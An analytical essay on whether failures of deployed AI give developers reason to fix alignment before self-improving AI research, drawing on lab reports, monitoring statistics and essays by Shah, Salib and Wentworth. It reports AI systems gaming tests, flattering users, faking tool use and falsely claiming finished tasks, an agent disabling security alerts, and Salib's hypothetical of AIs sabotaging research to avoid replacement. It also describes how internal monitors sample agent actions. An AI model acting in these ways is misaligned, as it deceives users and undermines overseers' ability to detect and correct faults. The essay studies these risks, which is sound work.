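# Whether feedback from deployed AI gives developers reason to solve alignment before recursive self-improvement

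## The argument and the terms it depends on

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. It causes most concern when combined with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do that research better. A flaw that developers hadn't corrected by then could carry over into systems too capable for anyone to correct. Some forecasters expect ordinary commerce to remove much of this danger beforehand. They argue that AI systems must do useful work before they can improve themselves, and that misaligned systems do bad work, so developers will have reason to solve alignment early.

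Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug and run the tests. The assistant can't find the bug, so it rewrites the test to pass whatever the code does. The programmer has paid for a defective product. This is also a small instance of misalignment, because the assistant made the test pass instead of fixing the bug as the programmer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. If all misalignment looked like this, any company that wanted to keep its customers would have to work on alignment, whatever it thought about the distant future. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker comes close to saying so in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), when he asks how an instruction to write code differs from an instruction not to kill everyone.

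### The six steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Useful work comes before self-improvement. AI systems spend a substantial period doing valuable work before they can carry AI research forward by themselves.
2. Misalignment shows in that work. The tendencies that would make a much stronger system dangerous already cause faults in the weaker one's everyday output.
3. Developers notice. Word of the faults reaches people who can change the system, and those people recognise what they are looking at.
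4. The faults cost the developer something, such as customers, damages or the time of its own staff.
5. Developers repair the cause and do not merely suppress the symptom.
6. The repair holds in stronger systems, and developers complete it before time runs out.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave an early version of the argument in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He expected AI systems to have smaller failures before any that caused human extinction, and he expected researchers to learn from them. He put the chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people at about 90 per cent, even without extra effort from people worried about the long-term future, and called the figure extremely rough. He said several people would disagree that developers fix the causes of failures, and would expect them to patch the surface problem,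 relaunch the system and hope it works.

Shah's evidence on that point was algorithmic fairness. After people noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports the claim that visible failures attract research, but it is weaker evidence that the research fixes them. It also gives no reassurance about failures that should lead companies to stop using a system.

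His interviewers also asked about failures that nobody recognises. Shah replied that if deception by an AI system did lead to extinction, he would be very surprised if nobody had seen a milder case earlier, though he admitted he had no particular argument that this could not happen. Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind when Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast in December 2025. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work.) He still expected to see problems coming, but granted some risk that what works on today's systems will not carry over to systems powerful enough to take control.

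The conclusion depends on all six steps. A developer that notices every fault and pays dearly for each one gains little safety if its repairs teach the system to fail out of sight, and a sound repair is of little use if it arrives a year after the system that needed it. The obvious way to assess such a chain is to give each step a probability and multiply. Six steps at 90 per cent each would then give 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. That calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they are not. The correct product uses conditional probabilities:

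P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

If each step has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold can lie anywhere between 40 per cent, if no two steps ever fail together, and 90 per cent, if they always fail together. Common causes move the chance towards the upper figure. Gradual progress lengthens the period of useful work, gives developers longer to notice faults and allows more attempts at repair. AI systems that were good at concealing their faults would undermine several steps at once, since developers would at first lose nothing from the hidden faults and would not repair them. But some steps can make others less likely to hold. A developer hurrying to fix an expensive, embarrassing failure may well treat only the symptom. The number of steps alone is therefore no reason to think the conclusion improbable, and evidence about one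 step should usually change one's estimate of the others.

### Deployment, and alignment with whom

Deployment means putting an AI system to real work, as opposed to training or testing it. It includes internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the system, often before a public release or without one. A company can automate its research with a system that no customer has used, so the useful work in the first step may happen entirely within the company. Failures in internal use do not lose the company sales, but they still give it information. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed.

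Alignment raises the question of whose intentions count. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, distinguishes two problems. Direct alignment concerns whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns the system's effects on larger groups or on society, including externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those who make the decisions and profit from them. The coding assistant with the rewritten test fails at direct alignment. An assistant that writes phishing emails for a fraudster does what its operator wants but harms other people, who are not its customers and so have no subscription to cancel.

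Commercial pressure mainly pushes developers towards direct alignment, because operators pay for the systems. Korinek and Balwit look to more robust engineering for direct alignment and to governance for social alignment. By governance they mean enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and designing new ones for the systems themselves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) includes both kinds of alignment in its definition of misalignment, which covers behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent".

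A system that escaped human control would fail on both counts. Shah took some reassurance from this, since extinction would be as bad for the people who run AI companies as for everyone else. That is a reasonable point, but the externality remains, because a company that takes a small risk of catastrophe to stay ahead of its rivals keeps much of the gain, while the risk falls on billions of people who get none of it.

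### What "before self-improvement" means

People in the field use the term "recursive self-improvement" for quite different things. OpenAI's usage is among the loosest. In a policy document quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company describes it as AI development "itself accelerated by AI" and reports early signs of it in current systems. By that definition, self-improvement has already begun, so it is too late to argue about what developers will do beforehand. The argument only makes sense if the term refers to a later point, and there are three stages to choose from.

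In AI-assisted research, people direct the work and AI systems do a growing part of it. OpenAI was at this stage in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting for its researchers, and that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed over. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as these figures, because research has many bottlenecks.

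Fully automated research begins when AI systems can choose the questions, run the experiments and judge the results without people. OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher one of its main goals. According to its *Built for broad benefit*, AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research "in tandem with our own researchers" by March 2028, which would not yet be full automation.

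The last stage is self-sustaining acceleration, in which each generation of systems shortens the time to the next. Automation does not guarantee this, because fully automated research could still advance at a steady pace if good ideas become harder to find or experiments have to wait for computing power. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that starts slowly would probably be fast in its final stages.

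How much the argument has to prove depends on which stage is treated as the deadline. Self-sustaining acceleration is the most generous deadline, because developers can keep finding and fixing faults throughout the period of automated research, with automated researchers to help. OpenAI is counting on that help, and wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that sufficient progress on alignment will require AI systems to "iterate alongside us". Under this plan, developers do much of the alignment work during automation, so the systems that assist them must already be trustworthy enough for the job. A research assistant that fakes a test result does more damage in an alignment study than in work on a shopping website.

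### From the lone project to the gradual picture

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, and forecasters have argued about its speed for nearly two decades. In the older picture, a small group makes a breakthrough and its system improves itself before anyone else has used it. None of the six steps starts, because there are no customers to complain, and the first serious failure may leave no chance to correct it.

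The rival view is that AI will have large commercial effects well before it has overwhelming ones. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces this view from the economist Robin Hanson, who defended a version in 2008, to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Hanson expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, which now seems less plausible because machine learning has advanced faster. Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) does not depend on uploads. He reasoned that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of a thing than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AGI first, and that system will already transform the economy. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff, went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in an exchange that the two then published.

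Other gradualists argue that AI needs feedback from use in order to progress. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan holds that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In their conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises his idea by saying that a self-driving car has to encounter failures on real roads to learn from them, which takes time, and that people may be reluctant to serve as guinea pigs.

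"Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's position, however. His *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A four-year doubling would be faster growth than any large economy has known. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours' summary of his 2026 Hinton Lectures, he expected much faster gains in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. One can accept that takeoff will be gradual and that useful work will come first, and still doubt that there will be enough time for the repairs.

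### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has adopted the gradual picture as a policy called iterative deployment, in which it releases successively stronger systems in order to learn from each before the next. In 2023 OpenAI argued that continual learning from less powerful versions would minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". It wanted a tight feedback loop because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning in the abstract very difficult. It also argued that gradual release would give governments and the public time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

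The 2025 document bases the policy more openly on a view of how AI develops. OpenAI reasoned that if AGI arrives in one jump, a developer can only practise for that moment and treat present systems with more caution than their power warrants, as the company did when it initially held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019. If AGI is instead one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, OpenAI argued, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this account of GPT-2. He said the company had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was entirely consistent with its later philosophy. If he is right, OpenAI was wrong to present caution before release and learning from release as alternatives.

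The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation long pessimistic about alignment, has a more basic complaint. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* finds it unclear what OpenAI means by "continuous" and objects that the plan for surviving superintelligence relies on assumptions that OpenAI has not proved. OpenAI had already conceded part of this when it warned against assuming "alignment by default" and described insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. It makes a similar concession in the rules of its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Under these rules, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and for "Critical" capability it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it intends to deploy the model. A developer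 whose model reaches either threshold therefore needs some of its knowledge about safety before the model is in use.

The six-step argument also relies on a motive that OpenAI's 2023 case for iterative deployment did not. OpenAI argued that developers learn things from use that they do not learn from theory and testing. The six-step argument adds that failures in use will hurt developers enough to make them act on what they learn. OpenAI instead treated the pursuit of profit as a hazard, and cited the cap it then had on shareholders' returns as a protection against the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

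### Existence, aim and timing

The argument raises three separate questions, and a favorable answer to one can obscure problems with another. The first is whether an incentive exists, which depends on who notices a failure and who bears the consequences. This is easy to answer for the coding assistant if the programmer looks at the test. It is harder when the person harmed is outside the transaction or when the faulty work looks fine.

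A strong incentive can still be directed at the wrong goal. The programmer's complaint gives the developer a reason to stop complaints. Training the assistant to do honest work would stop them, but training that made it better at faking tests without programmers noticing would also stop them for a while. Sales might be the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal in a system doing alignment research.

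Whether a fix comes in time depends on two intervals. The first is the repair cycle, the time from a failure's first occurrence to the deployment of a tested fix. The second is the time until a system arrives for which the fix no longer works, or whose first serious failure cannot be undone. If the second interval is shorter, a developer will be too late even with every reason to act and a correct understanding of what needs repair.

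## Whether practical use comes before automated AI research

The first of the six steps is that AI systems will do useful work for a substantial period before they can advance AI research by themselves. In a loose sense, this has already happened, since people have paid for AI systems for years and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claims to have completely automated its research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described recursive self-improvement as not yet achieved and not inevitable, but possible sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

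The most important faults, however, are those in systems good enough to do AI research. If a developer uses its best system for research first and sells it later or never, customers' complaints will always concern an older, weaker one. The dispute is therefore about how developers will use their strongest systems, and in what order.

### The case that broad use comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett set out the economic case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They begin with the small share of economic growth that comes from research and development. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year between 1988 and 2022 to privately funded R&D, and Erdil and Barnett add about as much again for public R&D. Labour productivity grew by about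 1.9 per cent a year over the same period, so R&D accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings, better management and learning on the job.

By one estimate, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so a company that wants to earn money from automation should start with ordinary jobs. Much of the benefit of a company's research also goes to others.

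Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They went through 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The others require doing laboratory work, coordinating with colleagues or managing long projects. An AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so they expect several disruptive waves of automation, visible to everyone, before AI takes over research.

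The need for computing power is another reason to expect practical use first. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, and a company with thousands of automated researchers would soon have more ideas than it could test. It would need money to buy more chips, and customers are the obvious source. Erdil and Barnett therefore consider runaway progress through better software alone unlikely, though they admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception.

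This is a strong argument about where most of the money is, but a weaker one about what happens first. A developer can use a new model for its own research on the day training ends and sell it a few months later. It also keeps most of the benefit of that research, since it can keep its methods secret and sell access to the better model that results. The medical scientist is also a poor comparison for the AI researcher, who runs experiments on a computer and doesn't handle tissue samples.

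### The case that research comes first

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the opposite order. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models to be good at AI research. It keeps the strongest ones for its own staff and releases a smaller version of one of them only months later. It does this to stay ahead of its rivals, because a model that speeds up research helps it build the next model sooner, and selling that model would give rivals the same help. The public uses AI widely and complains about it loudly, but the complaints concern models that the company has already replaced internally.

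By late 2026 there was some evidence of such a gap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. AP (2026) reported in November that METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and reports METR's view that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration is visible only if one counts unreleased Anthropic models that are stronger than its public ones.

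A delay of a few weeks between internal use and release would only slightly weaken the six-step argument. A delay long enough for the model to help build its successor before release would weaken it more, because customers' experience with the model couldn't affect how the developer built that successor.

Safe Superintelligence took an extreme research-first approach, planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever co-founded the company in June 2024, after leaving his job as OpenAI's chief scientist. The founders said that being free from short-term commercial pressure was an advantage for safety. Investors gave the company billions of dollars, which shows that a developer with a famous founder can pay for computing power without customers, at least for a while.

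In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, though he still saw merit in staying out of the commercial race. One of his reasons was that people find very powerful AI hard to imagine and need to see it. This suggests that the public and governments will learn from gradual release. For the six-step argument to hold, the developer must also learn something before the next system is finished.

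### Coding as product and as research

Coding makes it hard to say whether practical use comes before automated AI research, because AI researchers spend much of their time writing and fixing code, and customers pay for the same skill. Anthropic reports in its economic research that use of Claude remains concentrated in certain tasks, most of them related to coding. Its coding agent, Claude Code, makes about 2.6 million changes a week to public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 4.5 per cent of the total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

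This overlap partly helps the six-step argument. A customer who catches the assistant rewriting a test has found a fault that would also spoil AI research, so the developer has two reasons to correct it. But the overlap also means that a company can bring automated research closer just by serving its customers well, without ever deciding to begin it. There may then be no pause between practical use and self-improvement in which to fix the remaining faults.

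Customers who use AI to write code also test some of its research skills better than others. If a program crashes, they know at once that something is wrong. But much of the difficulty in research is choosing which experiment to run and deciding whether an unexpected result is a discovery or a mistake. Few customers ask a coding assistant to do either, and those who do may wait months to learn whether it did so well.

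The Next Web reports that human review became the main bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and that Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If writing code takes half the time of a project and a machine then does it instantly, the project still takes half as long as before. To go faster, the company must speed up the remaining work, including review, so there is a temptation to hand the checking to AI as well. But staff have their best chance of noticing that something is wrong during review.

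### How much AI research the systems already do

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes a disagreement about what AI's growing part in research means. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Developers have since published figures on their own research, which help a little in settling the question.

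The simplest figure is the share of code that AI writes. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But the amount of code is a poor measure of research, because AI can write a long program where a person would have written a short one, and a researcher may spend a week deciding on a ten-line change. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting impressive numbers. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick writes in *RSI Is the New AGI* that the company's account contains some navel-gazing and some marketing, along with many sincere beliefs.

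In September 2026 Anthropic published a more careful measure, the R&D Automation Index. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, which Anthropic calls "collaborates", AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. To reach AL5, a system would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution on its own.

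By this measure, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least the "collaborates" level, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The rise is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but the precise figure deserves little weight.

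In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing, and partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate greatly before it is fully automated. This matters for the first step because such an acceleration could shorten the period of useful work while people are still in charge.

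In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. The system still needed frequent human help with tasks that took several hours. OpenAI's measure differs from Anthropic's and can't be converted into it, but both companies describe a stage in which AI assists with research.

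The first step of the argument has been correct so far, because a long period of commercial use came before this stage. The figures are much less reassuring about how long this stage will last.

### Feedback inside the company and outside it

If developers use their strongest systems for AI research first, their own staff will be the first to encounter the systems' faults. Whether developers lose important feedback this way depends on what staff can learn that customers can't, and vice versa.

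Public use tests a system under more varied conditions than use inside the company does. In one study of Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Such users bring unusual projects, bad instructions and old computers, and some try to make the system misbehave. A company's engineers share tools and habits, and they know what the system is supposed to do.

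Internal use is no longer small, however. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000 of them, about one in 47,000. A second monitor examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, of which about 50 went to a person. Internal use therefore produces plenty of information, but people look at only about one in 2,000 of even the flagged records. Whether they see the important faults depends on how well the software chooses those records.

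Staff have some advantages over customers. They can inspect the full record of what an agent did, trace a fault back to the training that may have caused it, and talk to the people who can change the system. They also use the agents for the work that would make self-improvement possible. OpenAI found failures through limited internal use that its tests had missed, so this kind of feedback can be valuable.

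Tolerance of faults is harder to assess. Staff will put up with a clumsy or unreliable system if it saves them time, and because they are used to it, they may also put up with behaviour that would alarm an outsider. But when an agent wastes a week of the company's computing power, the company bears the whole loss, which gives it a more direct reason to act than a stranger's complaint would. This incentive covers only harm that affects the company. If an agent introduces a subtle flaw into the training of the next model and the new model still performs well, the company loses nothing at first, and the people who eventually suffer may be its customers or people with no connection to it.

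A misaligned system that answers customers' questions can do harm in many places, but only one used internally for AI research helps train its successor, and it may do so before anyone outside the company knows the system exists. The secrecy also creates a political danger, since the few people who control a much stronger system could gain a great deal of power before anyone else could object.

The biggest disadvantage of internal use, compared with public release, is that it gets less outside scrutiny. Journalists, academics and competitors can test a product only after it is released. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public needs more information about what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment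 teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents.

METR's investigation shows both the value and the limits of such access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable commercial motive, and it would apply equally to any company whose research was going well. Other experts therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

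Internal use also lets a developer apply its automated labour to safety. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic gave about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development to safety work. The share was about 12 per cent for the AI-driven part of that research. The company called these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs more thought than computing power, as Business Today notes. Even so, most of the extra research capacity went to other work.

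### Whether AI systems would decline to improve themselves

So far this section has treated the order of events as depending on what developers choose to do. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, considers the AI systems' own reasons for acting. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a system able to build a more capable successor would often have good reason not to. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, and his argument doesn't require it to have feelings.

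An AI system with its own goals would face the same alignment problem that people face now, because a more capable successor might pursue different goals and compete with it for resources. Giving the successor the same training objective would not be enough, since systems often learn goals that only correlated with success in training. In Salib's example, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training. When the researchers put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. A system that learned its goals this way couldn't simply copy them into a successor, because they would be spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read. Salib concludes that aligning a successor would be roughly as hard for an AI system as for people.

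What happens then depends on the order in which the AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. Salib works through all six possible orders.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the system does | Danger at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, risk recognition, alignment | Improves itself at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
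| Self-improvement, alignment, risk recognition | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| Risk recognition, self-improvement, alignment | Pauses from the start | Low |
| Risk recognition, alignment, self-improvement | Pauses from the start | Low |
| Alignment, risk recognition, self-improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, risk recognition | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

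Salib expects easier abilities to appear before harder ones. Most people can understand why a powerful misaligned AI would be dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore considers it by far the most likely that AI will first become able to recognize the risk, then to improve itself, and then to solve alignment. He is less worried than the table suggests about the orders in which alignment comes before self-improvement, because those orders would be likely only if alignment were the easier problem, in which case people would probably solve it soon.

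He predicts that progress will level off once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment before the systems did. Such a plateau would greatly help the six-step argument, because it would give developers a long period of useful work at a level where they could still correct mistakes.

Salib's prediction depends mostly on the qualification that AI systems have a say. Developers train their systems to do research on request, and they can retrain or replace one that refuses. Salib accepts that people could waste the opportunity by pushing AI beyond human level themselves, including by running millions of human-level systems together. He also accepts that they could use narrow tools with no awareness of having goals. Anthropic's research in 2026 looks more like these exceptions than his main case, because people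 set the direction, tens of thousands of agents do much of the work, and the pace has gone up. This suggests that developers may pass the point at which he expects a plateau without noticing one, though it doesn't refute his prediction, which concerns systems able to improve themselves without people.

Salib suggests that AI systems with reason to avoid being superseded might try to stop people from building better ones by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing false results that lead researchers into dead ends. The developer would lose time and money, so it would have a reason to look for the cause. But it might mistake the bugs for ordinary errors, fix them one at a time and keep using the system that planted them.

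## How failures in use come to a developer's notice

The third step of the argument is that developers notice their systems' faults and recognise them as faults. Developers can learn of a fault from users, their own records, outside researchers, journalists, or people whom the system has harmed.

### Complaints, logs and outsiders

Users' complaints cost the developer almost nothing and often explain what went wrong. A programmer who finds that the model rewrote a test can describe what she asked for and attach the code. But people complain only about faults they can see and dislike. They don't report faulty work that looks right, and they may reward a fault they enjoy. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* recounts that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and got a model that flattered its users.

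Users may see little of what goes wrong in a deployed model, as a fault in GPT-5.1 shows. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The answer could still be right, so the user had little reason to complain.

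A developer's usage logs record such behaviour whether or not anyone complains. Staff could not read them all, so developers have AI models review them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a version of GPT-5 to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The model flagged about 259 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 for falsely claiming to have finished a task, and about 207 for misreporting or inventing the results of using a tool. OpenAI has also had reasoning models study users' reactions for signs that a reply failed to help. This can expose faults that the users did not notice, including kinds nobody had thought to look for.

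But the logs have gaps. The ChatGPT sample left out Enterprise customers, companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API, all work by the coding agent Codex, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to learn from their data. Reviewers also often need the model's written reasoning to tell deception from error, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models' reasoning may be harder to read. Monitoring can also fail by accident. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) mentions an agent at OpenAI that switched off security alerts because it misread a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them too.

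Outside researchers can publish findings that a developer would rather keep private, but they rarely have access to the developer's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well public data can substitute for them. They had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private data. The estimates from public data were off by a factor of about three on average, which is accurate enough to tell common faults from rare ones. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Outsiders can therefore check chatbots fairly well, but they can check agents only poorly, and agents are the systems that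 would carry out AI research.

When an AI system harms people who never used it, victims and journalists can report the harm. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems in July 2026, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A victim like Hugging Face has technical staff and a strong reason to investigate. But someone who is rejected for a job by a faulty screening system may never learn that AI was involved, and if nobody else notices the fault, journalists can't report it.

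### A fault that occurs once in a million tasks

The great advantage of real use over testing is its volume. Suppose a fault occurs at random in a proportion *p* of tasks, and somebody notices and reports a proportion *r* of the occurrences. Over *n* tasks, the chance that the developer receives at least one report is:

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ

If a fault occurs once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding it, even if the testers always recognise it. In ten million real tasks, the fault would occur about ten times. If users report one in ten occurrences, the developer would receive one report on average, with about a 63 per cent chance of receiving at least one.

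| Tasks | Share of occurrences reported | Reports expected | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 in a test | All | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million in use | One in 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million in use | One in 10 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million in use | One in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

The last row shows that if users report only one occurrence in a thousand, ten million real tasks are no better than the small test at revealing a fault. The reporting rate could easily be that low for a fault that makes bad work look good.

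A single report may not be enough either, because it arrives among thousands of others and may look like a one-off mistake. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour once it had appeared ten times. With a sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new kinds that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear in such a sample less than once on average.

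That gap may be acceptable for a shopping assistant. But a fault that common would have occurred about a thousand times among the billion or more decisions that Anthropic's internal monitor checked in August 2026.

The calculation also assumes that the fault has some chance of occurring in the tasks people now give the system. The overall rate is an average over different conditions:

*p* = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(fault | condition)

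An agent might be disposed to approve its own faulty work if it had the authority. While every customer reserves approval for a person, the probability that the agent has that authority is zero, so the fault adds nothing to *p*, however likely it would be if the agent did have it. Increasing the number of tasks from ten million to ten billion would not reveal the fault. Once a company gives the agent that authority, the fault could immediately become common.

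This matters for the second step of the argument as well as the third. A long record without serious failures is good evidence of how a system behaves in the conditions where people have used it. Its relevance to a more capable system with more authority depends on how similar the conditions are, and developers can't learn that from more use under the old conditions.

### Wentworth's case against iteration

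In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that this usually works and that humanity would probably survive if it worked for alignment. He therefore thinks people who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on the cases where it fails. Two such cases are well known. AI may improve too suddenly to allow a second attempt, or it may behave well in order to deceive its developers. Most of the essay concerns simpler failures that require neither sudden improvement nor deception.

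People can reward a system for hiding its problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard shows fewer of them while the customers' problems continue. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's behaviour and developers train it on those judgements, has the same weakness. It fixes some problems but also favours behaviour that human judges mistakenly approve of. This can happen without the system being clever or intending to deceive. In a real case, an AI system learned to hold a robotic hand in front of a ball so that the hand appeared to be grasping it.

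People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works perfectly and the person shares the plans, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Asking an AI for warnings might not help. If one adviser warned a medieval lord that a gunpowder recipe would explode and a rival disagreed, a lord who had never heard of gunpowder could find out who was right only by following a dangerous recipe he didn't understand. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became apparent only after decades of widespread use.

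The generator and the petrol correspond to different terms in the calculation above. The generator's failure doesn't occur until somebody tries to turn the generator into a bomb. Leaded petrol did harm from the beginning, but almost nobody reported it because drivers couldn't connect the harm with the fuel. More use would eventually reveal the petrol's harm, though perhaps after most of the damage was done.

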